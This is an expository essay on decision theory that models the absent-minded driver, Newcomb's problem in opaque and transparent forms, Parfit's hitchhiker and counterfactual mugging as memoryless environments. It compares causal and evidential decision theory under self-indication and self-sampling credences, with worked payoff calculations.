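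Without that step, a causal halfer who chooses among coins is worse off than the table suggests. If he will toss a coin with bias $b$ towards continuing, he has credence $b$ that it will land that way. But SSA divides this credence between two exits, so, given that he is at the first, his credence that the coin will land on continuing is only $b/(2-b)$. For a fair coin this is $1/3$. With these odds, he always rates a coin of intermediate bias below the better of continuing for certain and leaving for certain. He prefers to continue for certain if he expects to continue with probability below about 0.74, and to leave for certain if he expects a higher probability. Whichever coin he expects to use, another option looks better to him. The table's 0.743 is stable only because the causal test compares the acts themselves, whose values do not depend on how he expects a coin to land.

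Schwarz also criticises the solution of Aumann and colleagues for identifying a stable coin without ranking the others, which would matter to a driver who had no coin of bias $2/3$ or had to pay for one. The criticism is fair, and a driver who has only a fair coin will not pass any causal test by using it. But Schwarz is wrong that no coin is stable if the first exit also leads to a motel, with utility 1. The advantage of continuing is then $(3-3p)-3p=3-6p$, which is zero at $p=1/2$, where the ex ante utility, $1+3p-3p^2$, is also highest.

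His remaining objection is that a driver who follows CDT with SIA finds all coins equally good once he expects to use the $2/3$ coin. He then seems to have no reason to use that coin, even though it is the best policy, and no ground for being certain that he will. In *Lost memories and useless coins*, Schwarz observes that the driver may even be in stable indecision between several coins, provided that their expected bias is $2/3$. For an EDT halfer, by contrast, the $2/3$ coin is strictly better than every other. Schwarz concludes that all four pairings lead to interestingly different solutions.

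### Death in Damascus

The same kind of indifference causes trouble for CDT in Death in Damascus, in which Death has predicted where a man will be tomorrow and is waiting for him there. The man can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. In *Absentmindedness and persistent instability*, Schwarz uses the case to illustrate an unstable decision problem, where deciding on either act makes the other preferable. Schwarz also says that on one interpretation the absent-minded driver's problem remains unstable even if he is allowed to randomise.

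Suppose the man in Damascus is a CDT agent who looks for a stable policy. If he settles on a fifty-fifty choice, he finds both cities equally good and expects to survive with probability $1/2$. Suppose that, as part of the same choice, he can also buy a \$1 ticket that pays \$10 if he survives. He values the ticket at \$5 and buys it. But if Death can foresee even the outcome of a random choice, the man never survives and the ticket is worthless. The seller can buy it back afterwards for a cent and is certain to make 99 cents. The causal solution to the driver's problem relies on stability in the same way, so one might worry that forgetting alone could expose a CDT agent to a sure loss.

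The driver assumes that his random choices at the two exits are independent, and he is right, because he makes a new draw each time. His estimate of $8/5$ is correct as an average over the exits he passes. The man in Damascus, by contrast, assumes that his random choice is independent of Death's prediction, when the two always match. If Death had only a copy of the man, which made its own fifty-fifty draw, the man would survive half the time and the \$1 ticket would be worth \$5.

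Taylor's theorem extends this to any bets that can be written into a memoryless environment. Once the bets are part of the problem, the ex ante optimal policy is optimal with them included and still passes the causal test, so a CDT agent with SIA credences never has to accept a losing bet instead of following that policy. The agent may still settle on a worse policy that also passes. This cannot happen in the driver problem with payoffs of 0, 4 and 1, but it can with other payoffs.

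## Newcomb's problem with an opaque box

Newcomb's problem involves a predictor instead of a forgetful driver. The physicist William Newcomb devised the puzzle, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one containing \$1,000 and an opaque one containing either \$1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"), and she keeps the contents. The predictor has already forecast her choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it expected her to one-box and left the box empty otherwise. She knows all this, and knows that the predictor is almost always right.

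### Why CDT takes both boxes

Let $f$ be the agent's credence that the opaque box is full. One-boxing is worth $1{,}000{,}000f$ and two-boxing is worth $1{,}000{,}000f+1{,}000$. Her choice cannot affect what the predictor did earlier, so CDT uses the same $f$ for both acts, and two-boxing is worth \$1,000 more whatever $f$ is. EDT instead uses the probability that the box is full given each act, which is close to 1 for one-boxing and close to 0 for two-boxing. An EDT agent therefore compares nearly \$1,000,000 with a little over \$1,000 and takes one box. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Radford Neal (2026) calculates that EDT recommends one-boxing whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05 per cent.

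Nozick favoured two-boxing, and strengthened the case for it by imagining a friend who can see into both boxes. Whether the opaque box is full or empty, the friend would want the agent to take both boxes. The agent knows this even though the friend cannot tell her.

This argument relies on her being sure that the predictor has already acted. In Taylor's version of the problem she cannot be sure of that, because she may be the copy that the predictor runs.

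### The environment

The agent acts in three states. The first is "Simulation", where one-boxing leads to "Full" and two-boxing leads to "Empty". In Full, the real agent gets \$1,000,000 if she one-boxes and \$1,001,000 if she two-boxes. In Empty, she gets nothing if she one-boxes and \$1,000 if she two-boxes. The agent observes the same thing in all three states, a visible \$1,000 beside a closed box, so a policy is again a single number $p$, here the probability of one-boxing.

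The copy and the real agent draw their actions independently from the same policy. The ex ante expected utility is therefore

$$V_\pi(s_0)=1{,}000{,}000\,p^2+1{,}001{,}000\,p(1-p)+1{,}000\,(1-p)^2,$$

which simplifies to

$$V_\pi(s_0)=1{,}000{,}000\,p+1{,}000\,(1-p).$$

The first term comes from the copy's choice, which fills the box with probability $p$, and the second from the real agent's choice, which adds the visible \$1,000 with probability $1-p$. The total increases with $p$, so the best policy is to always one-box, which yields \$1,000,000. If the agent could choose separately each time, she would one-box in the simulation and two-box in reality, but she observes the same thing both times, so the same $p$ applies to both choices.

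The computer scientist Scott Aaronson gives the same formula in *Dude, it's like you read my mind* (2005), replying to people who hope to escape the problem by tossing a coin. His predictor calculates the probability $p$ and fills the box with that probability, which has the same effect as consulting a copy once. Neither kind of predictor is reliable when the agent randomises, since at $p=1/2$ the prediction is right only half the time. Nozick had dealt with this by stipulating that the predictor leaves the box empty for anyone who decides at random. The environment omits this stipulation because a single action returned by a copy does not show whether the copy chose it by tossing a coin. The best policy is the same either way, because the stipulation only lowers the value of policies that were already worse than always one-boxing.

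### The causal test

| State | $F_\pi(s)$ | $Q_\pi(s,\text{one-box})$ | $Q_\pi(s,\text{two-box})$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | $1$ | $1{,}000{,}000+1{,}000(1-p)$ | $1{,}000(1-p)$ |
| Full | $p$ | $1{,}000{,}000$ | $1{,}001{,}000$ |
| Empty | $1-p$ | $0$ | $1{,}000$ |

The term $1{,}000(1-p)$ in the first row is the expected amount the real agent will add later by taking the visible box. It is the same for both acts because the copy's choice does not affect the real agent's choice.

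One-boxing is better by 1,000,000 in Simulation and worse by 1,000 in each of the other two states. When the states are weighted by expected visits, its advantage is

$$1{,}000{,}000-1{,}000\,p-1{,}000\,(1-p)=999{,}000.$$

This is positive for every $p$, so always one-boxing is the only policy that passes. As in the driver's case, the advantage equals the slope of the ex ante utility.

Every run includes exactly two choices, one simulated and one real, so the agent's SIA credence in being the simulation is 1/2. Dividing 999,000 by the two expected visits gives the gain that she expects from one-boxing on the present occasion:

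$$\tfrac12\cdot 1{,}000{,}000-\tfrac12\cdot 1{,}000=499{,}500.$$

Neal and Cooper et al. both give this figure. SSA gives the same credence because the number of choices never varies, so halfers and thirders agree here. The credence does not have to be exactly 1/2, since one-boxing is the better act for a CDT agent as long as her credence in being the simulation is above 1/1001.

An EDT agent who is certain that the other instance will choose as she does expects to gain \$999,000 by one-boxing, twice the causal figure. Neal explains that the figure doubles because there are two instances, each of which contributes \$499,500 by one-boxing. He also shows that the dominance argument now favours one-boxing, which is better by \$499,500 whatever the other instance does. Since the agent is equally likely to be real or simulated, one can average her payoffs over the two possibilities. If the other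 instance one-boxes, she averages \$1,000,000 by one-boxing and \$500,500 by two-boxing. If the other instance two-boxes, she averages \$500,500 by one-boxing and \$1,000 by two-boxing.

### Choosing the prediction and the act together

Other theories recommend one box because they treat the choice as fixing both the prediction and the act. The Alignment Forum's article *Newcomb's Problem* describes one family of them, the logical decision theories, according to which an agent should decide as though choosing the output of her decision algorithm. In timeless decision theory, which belongs to this family, the agent's causal model includes a logical proposition about whether the algorithm outputs "one-box" or "two-box". This proposition affects both the prediction and her act, so she compares \$1,000,000 for one-boxing with \$1,000 for two-boxing.

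Cooper and colleagues mention several authors who place the choice upstream of the prediction in some such way, including Gary Drescher, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Wolfgang Spohn. They point out that the simulation approach differs because each instance can influence either the prediction or the physical act, but never both. A CDT agent in Taylor's environment thinks that one-boxing costs her \$1,000 if she is real and earns the real agent \$1,000,000 if she is simulated. In both cases she takes the other instance's behavior as given. She does not think that by one-boxing she will both fill the box and collect what is in it.

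This doesn't change the recommendation in Newcomb's problem, because the gain from one-boxing is the same whatever the other instance does. It would matter in a problem where one instance's best act depended on what the other would do.

### Who thought of it

Aaronson published the simulation argument in November 2005. He defines "you" as "anything that suffices to predict your future behavior." A person could base the choice of boxes on anything. In Aaronson's example, someone remembers a summer camp, counts the letters in "Camp Kirkville, Andrew, candy bar", and takes one box because the total is odd. A predictor that can reliably foresee this must also be able to foresee everything else about the person. Aaronson calls the task "you-complete", after the problems in computer science that are as hard as any in their class. He concludes that the predictor must be running a copy of the person,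 so she cannot know whether she is the original.

The argument first appeared in a research paper the following August, when Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, used it to illustrate how a fantastic assumption can mislead. He remarked that *Mind* had rejected a paper he wrote on the idea twenty years earlier, and that a blogger called Count Iblis had thought of it independently. David Lewis came close to it in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979), where he held that it was rational to take the visible thousand and also described simulation as the best example of a process that could predict such a choice. Neal finds it strange that Lewis and others could imagine a replica in a replica of their predicament without asking how they knew they were not the replica.

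Neal also answered Nozick's argument about the friend. If the agent is in a simulation, the friend may not exist, and a friend who does exist and understands the situation will advise her to take one box. The claim about the advice holds only if the friend is as unsure as the agent about whether the scene is real, since a friend who knew that they were both real would still recommend taking both boxes. But Nozick's argument works only if the advice is the same in every situation the agent might be in, and it isn't the same if she might be in the simulation.

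Aaronson and Neal stated the argument for Newcomb's problem alone. Taylor's theorem makes it one case of a general result.

### Simulations that do not care

The simulated agent never receives any money. Her choice determines what goes into the real box, and then the simulation presumably ends. When Aaronson repeated the argument in *Quantum Computing Since Democritus Lecture 18*, one reader asked what the simulated agent would find when she opened the box, and another suggested ending the simulation at that point. The question doesn't affect Taylor's environment, because its end states record only what the real agent takes home. This assumes that the agent wants the real agent to be rich, even if the real agent is somebody else.

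Aaronson stated the same assumption in reply to a comment on his post. Neal offered two ways to justify it. The simulated agent might have sympathy for the real one, or she might have intended all along to give the money to charity, in which case it does not matter to her which of the two she is.

Suppose instead that she does not care what happens to the real agent if she is the simulated one. Then her choice matters to her only if she is real, so CDT tells her to take both boxes. The copy reasons the same way, so the real agent finds the opaque box empty and leaves with \$1,000. The theorem does not rule this out, because it requires all instances to share a utility function, and these two have different ones.

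Neal doubts that such selfishness is coherent. He argues that if the simulated agent's concern for herself excludes a person who closely resembles her, it should also exclude her future self, since who she is changes from minute to minute. But an egoist could answer that her future self will develop out of her present one, whereas the real agent does not develop out of the simulation. A less ambitious reply is that the argument only requires the simulated agent to care a little about the real one. If the agent gives equal credence to being real and being simulated, one-boxing is better as long as the simulated agent values a dollar for the real agent at more than a tenth of a cent for herself.

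### Prediction without simulation

The first reader to comment on Aaronson's post objected that a predictor might not need a complete emulation, because it has to forecast only one choice and perhaps only a small part of the brain is relevant to that. Aaronson replied that the person could base the choice on any memory or feeling she liked, so whoever can predict the choice can predict anything else about her. Another reader doubted this, since people have limited computing power and cannot base a decision on just any aspect of their experience. A later commenter joked that if Aaronson's solution became famous, the predictor would only have to check whether a person had read it and agreed with it. The predictor would then fill the box for nearly everyone, and taking both boxes would be the better choice.

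Aaronson's reply works best for a predictor that is reliable about everybody, including people who count letters. Neal similarly argues that an accuracy of, say, 99.99 per cent would require a detailed simulation of the person's thoughts and surroundings, because a choice can depend on whether a certain memory surfaces or a pencil lead breaks. In his 2006 paper, he put the burden of proof on those who believe in accurate prediction without simulation or backward causation, asking them for at least a hint of how it could work. An agent that always applies the same simple rule is an easy example, because anyone who knows the rule can predict what the agent will do.

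Less accurate prediction certainly does not need a copy. Neal describes a predictor that sorts people into categories, such as college graduates with high blood pressure, and uses records of how often earlier members of each category took one box. He says that people facing this predictor should take both boxes, and supports this with a simpler case in which the predictor makes the same forecast for everybody. It fills the box for all participants if most people in the population are one-boxers, and for none of them otherwise. Suppose participants know that the share of one-boxers is either 80 or 20 per cent, consider the two equally likely, and regard themselves as typical. A participant who one-boxes has some evidence that one-boxers are in the majority, and the probability that the box is full becomes

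$$\frac{0.5\cdot 0.8}{0.5\cdot 0.8+0.5\cdot 0.2}=0.8.$$

EDT then expects \$800,000 from one-boxing and \$201,000 from two-boxing. Yet the box is full for everyone or for no one, and either way two-boxers get \$1,000 more than one-boxers.

In the natural encoding of this case as a memoryless environment, chance decides at the start whether the box is full. The only choice is then the real one, the ex ante utility is $500{,}000+1{,}000(1-p)$, and the best policy is to two-box, which the causal test also favours. This encoding assumes that the participant's policy has no bearing on what the rest of the population does. If she evaluated policies by what they indicate about people like her, she would favour one-boxing in advance, and an environment without copies could not represent her reasoning. One must therefore decide whether the environment contains a copy before applying Taylor's theorem.

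### Being certain that one is real

A CDT agent who is certain that she is real takes both boxes, no matter how the predictor made its forecast. She might be certain because she is conscious and thinks that a simulation would not be. Neal assumes the functionalist view that a sufficiently detailed simulation of a person is conscious. He allows that someone who rejects this view should treat prediction by an unconscious simulation like prediction from categories, and so take both boxes.

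Such an agent would do badly, because its simulation would go through the same steps, conclude that it is real and take both boxes, and the predictor would then leave the opaque box empty. Aaronson imagines someone who pinches herself to prove that she is real, and notes that her simulated double does the same.

Being certain that she is real would help the agent if her certainty came from something the simulation lacked. Suppose a green light is on in the real room and the predictor forgot to include it in the simulation. The environment then has two observations, and the best policy is to one-box when the light is off and two-box when it is on, which is worth \$1,001,000. A CDT agent would follow both parts of this policy, since she can tell from the light which instance she is. Without the light, the copy has any reason she has for thinking she is real.

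### Whether it is still Newcomb's problem

A causalist can object that the simulation argument addresses a different problem. In Newcomb's problem as philosophers usually understand it, the agent knows that the predictor either filled the box or left it empty before she began to deliberate. An agent who may be the simulation does not know this, and her choice may well help cause what goes into the box. Few causalists would deny that she should take one box there, but they would add that this has no bearing on what to do in the original problem.

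Neal accepts that the conditions of the problem can be read this way, but says that a Newcomb problem with a nearly perfect predictor is then impossible, since only simulation could make the predictor so accurate. He considers CDT correct on either reading, because it recommends two boxes when the prediction comes from categories and one box when it comes from a simulation. The strong intuition that one should take one box when the predictor is almost never wrong is then no evidence for EDT.

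Even a simulation may not perfectly predict a human's choice. Neal notes that, under quantum mechanics, no one can copy an unknown physical state exactly without disturbing it, and he suspects that some people's choices depend on details too fine to measure. A program on an ordinary digital computer would be much easier to predict, because the predictor could first run a copy of it in the same artificial surroundings. Neal treats this as a separate problem, because the standard one concerns human choices.

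Cooper and colleagues suggest a way to keep the simulation argument even when the predictor does not simulate anyone. Perhaps whether an agent should identify with something depends only on how that thing behaves or functions. If so, an agent who is sure the prediction will match her act should treat the prediction as if it were an exact copy of her, and give some credence to being part of the predictor's mind. CDT would then recommend one box in the original problem too, and we would not need to settle whether accurate prediction requires emulation or whether simulations are conscious.

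It is hard to say what counts as a copy. Suppose that, in the earlier example of the gene that causes both an illness and a taste for liquorice, the agent were sure that she had the gene if and only if she was about to eat some. If a perfect match with her act is enough to make something a copy, she should identify with the gene as well, and under CDT she should then give up harmless liquorice to avoid the illness. Cooper and colleagues observe that people who defend one-boxing on causal or nearly causal grounds often do so to avoid such advice in medical cases. They could reply that a gene does not function like a person making a choice, but a prediction may not either, if the predictor only looked up whether the agent had read Aaronson.

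## Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes

If both boxes are transparent, the agent sees whether the large one is full before she chooses. According to *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), the most common view is that she should then take both. CDT and EDT both recommend this, EDT because her choice is no longer evidence about the money once she can see it.

Yudkowsky and Soares credit the problem to Gary Drescher's *Good and Real* (2006). It must be stated carefully because an agent who sees the predictor's forecast can falsify it. Suppose she will take both boxes if the large one is full and only the large one if it is empty. If the predictor fills the large box if and only if it expects her to take one box, it will be wrong whether or not it fills the box. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023)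 describes two remedies. Meacham rules out such policies by stipulation. Drescher, like Yudkowsky and Soares, has the predictor forecast only what the agent would do on seeing the large box full, which it can do correctly for any deterministic policy.

If the large box can hold \$1 million, the small one holds \$1,000 and the predictor is 99 per cent accurate, MacDermott and colleagues calculate that CDT and EDT agents expect about \$11,000. The agents could raise this to \$990,010 by committing in advance to leave the \$1,000 whenever the large box is full. *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions whether an EDT agent would pay to commit herself if the predictor were perfect. She could put \$1,001 in escrow and forfeit it unless she took only the large box. But with a perfect predictor, one-boxing earns \$1 million with or without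 the escrow, so even a small fee might deter her. The post finds more promise in the idea that the agent may be inside the predictor's simulation, which is how Taylor's model represents the problem.

### Three states and two observations

Abram Demski used a version with smaller sums in his 2019 post. The small box contains \$100 and the large one contains \$1,000 or nothing. The predictor first runs a perfect simulation of the agent in which both boxes are full. If the simulated agent takes only the large box, the real agent also faces two full boxes. Otherwise the real agent finds the large box empty.

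The environment has the same three states as the opaque version, but the agent now makes one of two observations, "full" or "empty". Let $p$ be the probability that she takes only the large box when she sees it full, and suppose that she takes the \$100 when she sees it empty. The copy one-boxes with probability $p$, and the real agent then gets \$1,000 or \$1,100. If the copy takes both boxes, the real agent gets \$100. The ex ante expected utility is therefore

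$$V_\pi(s_0)=p\big(1{,}000p+1{,}100(1-p)\big)+100(1-p)=100+1{,}000p-100p^2.$$

This rises from 100 at $p=0$ to 1,000 at $p=1$, with a slope of $1{,}000-200p$.

| State | Observation | $F_\pi(s)$ | $Q_\pi(s,\text{one-box})$ | $Q_\pi(s,\text{two-box})$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | full | $1$ | $1{,}100-100p$ | $100$ |
| Full | full | $p$ | $1{,}000$ | $1{,}100$ |
| Empty | empty | $1-p$ | $0$ | $100$ |

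At the observation "full", the causal test combines the first two rows. One-boxing gains $1{,}000-100p$ in Simulation and loses 100 in Full, so its advantage is

$$(1{,}000-100p)-100p=1{,}000-200p,$$

which is again the slope of the ex ante utility. It is at least 800 for every possible $p$, so always taking one box on seeing a full one is the only stable choice.

The advantage depends on $p$ here because the real agent can respond to what she sees. In an opaque version with the same payoffs, it would be 900 whatever the policy. If she takes both boxes whenever the large one is full, a copy that one-boxes once raises her winnings from \$100 to \$1,100. If she always one-boxes on seeing a full box, the copy's choice is worth only \$900 to her, and she loses another \$100 by leaving the small box.

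### A full box that may not be full

Causal reasoning leads the agent to one-box because she does not know that the full box is real, even though taking both boxes always earns \$100 more when it is. Taylor's definition does not require what the agent sees in a state to be true, and in Simulation she sees \$1,000 that may not exist.

How much she should trust what she sees depends on her own policy. She expects to see a full box once as the copy and $p$ times as the real agent, so her SIA credence in being the copy is $1/(1+p)$. This is $1/2$ if she always one-boxes on seeing a full box, $2/3$ if she does so half the time, and 1 if she never does. In the last case, the copy always takes both boxes, so the real agent never sees a full one. A committed two-boxer who sees a full box must therefore conclude that she is being simulated. Taking both boxes then gains her nothing and costs the real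 agent \$1,000, so she has a reason to abandon her policy.

This argument is harder to avoid than its counterpart in the opaque problem, where a two-boxer can insist that she is real and accept that the box is probably empty. In the transparent problem, a two-boxer who insists that she is real and that the predictor is perfect has to explain why the box in front of her is full. She could suppose that she is about to change her mind, but then she isn't a committed two-boxer.

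An agent who always one-boxes on seeing a full box has some credence that she is the real agent rather than the copy, so she has to weigh both possibilities. One-boxing is worth \$1,000 in either case. Taking both boxes is worth \$100 if she is the copy and \$1,100 if she is real, which averages \$600 if the two are equally likely. One-boxing is better whenever her credence in being the copy is above $1/10$.

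SSA gives a different credence, $1-p/2$, because the number of times the agent sees a full box varies. At $p=1/2$, a halfer is 75 per cent confident of being the copy and a thirder about 67 per cent. For a CDT agent with SSA credences, the advantage of one-boxing is $1{,}000-650p+50p^2$. Its lowest value is 400, at $p=1$, so she always one-boxes, as a CDT agent with thirder credences does.

A perfect predictor never shows a two-boxer a full box, so asking what she would do on seeing one can sound contradictory. In the discussion of *Transparent Newcomb's Problem and the limitations of the Erasure framing*, the post's author answers by distinguishing an agent who is in a situation from a simulation of her being in it. An external observer can tell them apart even if the agent cannot. The author adds that an accurate simulation only has to make the same decisions, and could have the opposite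 utility function. Taylor's theorem would not cover such a copy, because it requires all instances to share a utility function.

### Other ways to justify leaving the \$100

Yudkowsky and Soares recommend one-boxing even when the agent is certain that the box is full. Like timeless decision theory, their functional decision theory treats both the act and the prediction as depending on the output of the agent's decision function. An agent who sees a full box considers what would follow if her function returned "take both" for the input "full". She concludes that the predictor would have foreseen this and that she would probably be looking at an empty box, so she takes one box.

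This reasoning works even if the predictor runs nothing that the agent could mistake for herself, but it requires her to work out what would be true if a fixed mathematical function had an output that it doesn't have. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that no satisfactory account of such reasoning exists and call this the main drawback of their theory relative to CDT. Taylor's agent needs only ordinary causal effects, but she has them only if there is a copy of her.

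The difference is clearer in Parfit's hitchhiker, which Yudkowsky and Soares consider equivalent to the transparent Newcomb problem. A driver finds someone dying in the desert and will take her to the city only if the driver predicts that she will pay \$1,000 on arrival. Once she is there, paying gains her nothing causally. To make CDT recommend payment, Taylor's model would have to represent the prediction as a copy who sees the city and decides whether to pay. The hitchhiker could then see the city and still not know whether she was in the desert. But the driver in the story is just very good at detecting lies. If the driver only reads the hitchhiker's face, the environment contains no copy, and a CDT agent who reaches the city keeps her money. Functional decision theory recommends paying in either case, as long as the prediction depends on the hitchhiker's decision function in the right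 way.

### The empty box that nobody sees

The calculation so far assumed that the agent takes the \$100 when the large box is empty. Let $r$ instead be the probability that she takes only the empty box and leaves with nothing. The ex ante expected utility becomes

$$V_\pi(s_0)=p(1{,}100-100p)+100(1-p)(1-r).$$

If $p$ is below 1, the real agent sometimes sees an empty box, and the best choice is $r=0$. At $p=1$ the agent never sees an empty box, so the last term vanishes and the value is 1,000 for every $r$. A policy of leaving the \$100 beside an empty box is therefore also ex ante optimal. The causal test doesn't exclude this policy, since any act passes it at an observation that never occurs.

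Neither standard therefore determines what an agent with the best policy should do if she somehow saw an empty box. By common sense she should take the \$100, because only one state in the environment looks like that, and her alternative there is nothing. There would be no such easy answer if several states shared that observation and called for different acts, because her SIA credences are undefined for an observation that never occurs under her policy.

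A predictor that sometimes makes mistakes removes this freedom. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, where the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, an agent who always one-boxes on seeing the million finds the box empty one time in a hundred. Taking the visible \$1,000 then adds \$10 to her expected winnings, so the best policy now specifies what to do at both observations.

### What the predictor shows the copy

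Demski's predictor shows the simulated agent a full box, but a predictor could just as well show it an empty one. *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem* compares these two designs for four kinds of agent. Whatever they see, one-boxers always take one box and two-boxers always take both. A "conformist" takes one box if the large one is full and both if it is empty, and a "rebel" does the reverse. The predictor rewards one-boxers and conformists if the simulated agent sees a full box, and one-boxers and rebels if it sees an empty one.

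With Demski's payoffs, changing the display also changes the best policy. Suppose the copy sees an empty large box, and the predictor fills the real one if the copy takes only that box. The copy does so with probability $r$, so

$$V_\pi(s_0)=r(1{,}100-100p)+100(1-r)^2.$$

The maximum is 1,100, at $p=0$ and $r=1$. The agent should leave the \$100 when the large box looks empty and take everything when it looks full. The causal test gives the same result. When she sees an empty box, she may be the copy, and one-boxing has an advantage of $900+200r-100p$, which is always positive. When she sees a full box, she knows that she is real, because this predictor never simulates a full box, and so she takes both.

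The predictor might also test the agent with both displays and fill the real box only if she takes one box each time.

| What the copy sees | Best choice on seeing "full" | Best choice on seeing "empty" | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A full box | One box | Either | \$1,000 |
| An empty box | Both boxes | One box | \$1,100 |
| Each in turn | One box | One box | \$1,000 |

In the last design, always taking both boxes earns only \$100, but it also passes the causal test because changing the response to one display is not enough to fill the box. The post says that an agent facing two simulations has a credence of $2/3$ that she is in one of them. This is correct until she looks at the boxes. If she always takes one box and sees that the large one is full, she can rule out the simulation with the empty box, and her credence falls to $1/2$.

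The description "fills the box if it expects the agent to one-box" fits all three rows of the table. The modeller has to choose one row, because the copy cannot act in Taylor's environment without an observation. Only the first row fits Drescher's wording.

### Conditioning on what one sees

Demski introduced the transparent problem to explain why he had come to prefer Taylor's environments to Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, in which each variable's probabilities depend on the variables whose arrows point to it. He had argued in earlier posts that CDT and EDT recommend the same act in suitably drawn networks if every available act has a probability above zero.

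A perfect predictor with transparent boxes violates that condition. If the agent sees a full box and takes it to be real, she can infer that she will one-box, so two-boxing has probability zero. (Demski's post has "one-boxing" here, but the argument requires two-boxing.) One way to keep every act possible is to require the agent to avoid any act she is nearly certain to perform. She would then have to take both boxes because she was so sure of taking one, which Demski found a very strange reason for two-boxing.

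Demski traced the trouble to how the networks handle observations. To find what the agent should do on seeing a full box, one sets the observation variable to "full" and updates everything else. MacDermott and colleagues' network for the transparent problem has an arrow from the prediction to the agent's decision, because she sees what the predictor did. Once the prediction is fixed, her choice gives no further evidence about the box, so an EDT agent takes both boxes, as does a CDT agent. As he put it, an agent in this setup cannot update on something and still rationally doubt it. In Taylor's environment, the agent updates only on the fact that the box looks full, which is true in both Simulation and Full.

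This objection applies more to the usual way of drawing the network than to networks in general. Demski thought a repair probably existed, though he found the attempts awkward. The copy's act affects what is in the real box, which affects the real agent's act, so a network without loops needs a separate variable for each act. The agent must then be unsure which act is hers, and no variable describing the boxes or the prediction represents that.

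MacDermott and colleagues obtain one-boxing from their network by having the agent choose a whole decision rule without conditioning on her observation. They say both changes are necessary for her to act as she would have committed to act. Taylor's CDT agent instead chooses a single act after updating on what she sees. She still one-boxes, because the environment allows what she sees to be false.

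Demski hoped that an agent could learn to reason in this way. He considered a learner that plays the transparent game many times and is occasionally made to explore by chance. It sees a real full box only in rounds where it one-boxes, so it never learns what happens when it sees a full box and takes both. A designer could therefore make it one-box by giving it a strong initial belief that taking both would be disastrous, or make it two-box with a strong initial belief that taking both would be wonderful. Demski suggested that the learner could get the missing evidence by simulating its own response to a full box and observing that the real box is empty in rounds where that response is to take both.

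He had not managed to turn this into a working method. He later added a note saying he no longer endorsed the post's research direction, though he stood by most of its specific observations. He also accepted Wei Dai's correction to the equation in the post's title. Neither the note nor the correction affects the argument about conditioning, which depends only on Taylor's definition and the transparent boxes.

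## Counterfactual mugging

In counterfactual mugging, the agent must decide whether to give money away knowing that she will get nothing in return. Vladimir Nesov introduced the problem in *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). A predictor, which he calls Omega, tells the agent that it tossed a fair coin and is asking her for \$100 because the coin landed tails. If the coin had landed heads, the predictor would have given her \$10,000, but only if she would have paid the \$100 after tails. The agent knows that the predictor is honest and can work out what she would have done. She knew nothing about the deal until the coin had landed.

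Nesov ruled out two easy reasons for paying. The predictor will never make the offer again, so the agent cannot pay now in the hope of collecting later. The coin also lands tails in nearly all branches of reality under the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, so she cannot justify paying on the grounds that another version of her is collecting the \$10,000.

The deal would be easier to accept if it were repeated. LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* notes that Yudkowsky argued for paying in that case, because it improves the agent's chance of getting \$10,000 in the next round, and that CDT seems to recommend this too. A commenter on Nesov's post pointed out that the philosopher Kenny Easwaran had described a similar problem in 2007, which he credited to Josh von Korff. A traveller in ancient Greece meets either a beggar or a god every day, and the god rewards travellers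 who would have given to the beggar. Over many days, a generous traveller comes out ahead. Nesov's agent, by contrast, is asked only once and loses \$100 if she pays.

### Before and after the toss

Judged before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of

$$\tfrac12\cdot 10{,}000-\tfrac12\cdot 100=4{,}950,$$

and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. The ex ante optimal policy is therefore to pay. An agent who had heard of the deal in time could have signed a contract that fined her \$1,000 for refusing, and after tails she would then have paid the \$100 to avoid the fine. Nesov gives this example to show what his agent lacks, since the coin has landed before she can sign anything.

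If she updates on tails, her credence that she could still receive the \$10,000 falls to zero. Paying then costs \$100 and has no good effects, so under CDT she should refuse. She should also refuse under EDT, because although paying is still evidence that she would have received \$10,000 after heads, her credence in heads is now zero.

### One request, two states

To write the problem as a memoryless environment, suppose that the predictor finds out what the agent would do by running a copy of her. From a start state with its own observation, the process moves to one of two states, heads or tails, with probability 1/2 each. After tails, the predictor tells the real agent that the coin landed tails and asks her for \$100. After heads, the real agent makes no decision. The predictor instead tells the copy that the coin landed tails, asks her for \$100, and gives the real agent \$10,000 if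 the copy pays.

The observation is the same in both states, so a policy is again a single number $p$, the probability of paying. Its ex ante expected utility is

$$V_\pi(s_0)=\tfrac12(-100p)+\tfrac12(10{,}000p)=4{,}950p,$$

which is highest when the agent always pays.

| State | $F_\pi(s)$ | $Q_\pi(s,\text{pay})$ | $Q_\pi(s,\text{refuse})$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real request (tails) | $1/2$ | $-100$ | $0$ |
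| Simulated request (heads) | $1/2$ | $10{,}000$ | $0$ |

In the causal test, paying gains 10,000 in one state and loses 100 in the other. Its advantage, weighted by expected visits, is 4,950 for every $p$, so always paying is the only policy that passes.

A CDT agent pays here because she learns nothing about the coin from the request. She was certain to receive it, either as herself after tails or as the copy after heads, so she still gives each result a credence of 1/2 after she is told that the coin landed tails. Paying is the better act whenever her credence in being the copy is above 1/101.

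SIA and SSA agree on 1/2 because every history contains exactly one request. CDT and EDT also agree on the value of paying, because no other instance in the same history could provide evidence. That value is the same before the toss and at the moment of the request, whereas the absent-minded driver's estimate of his prospects rises when he reaches an exit.

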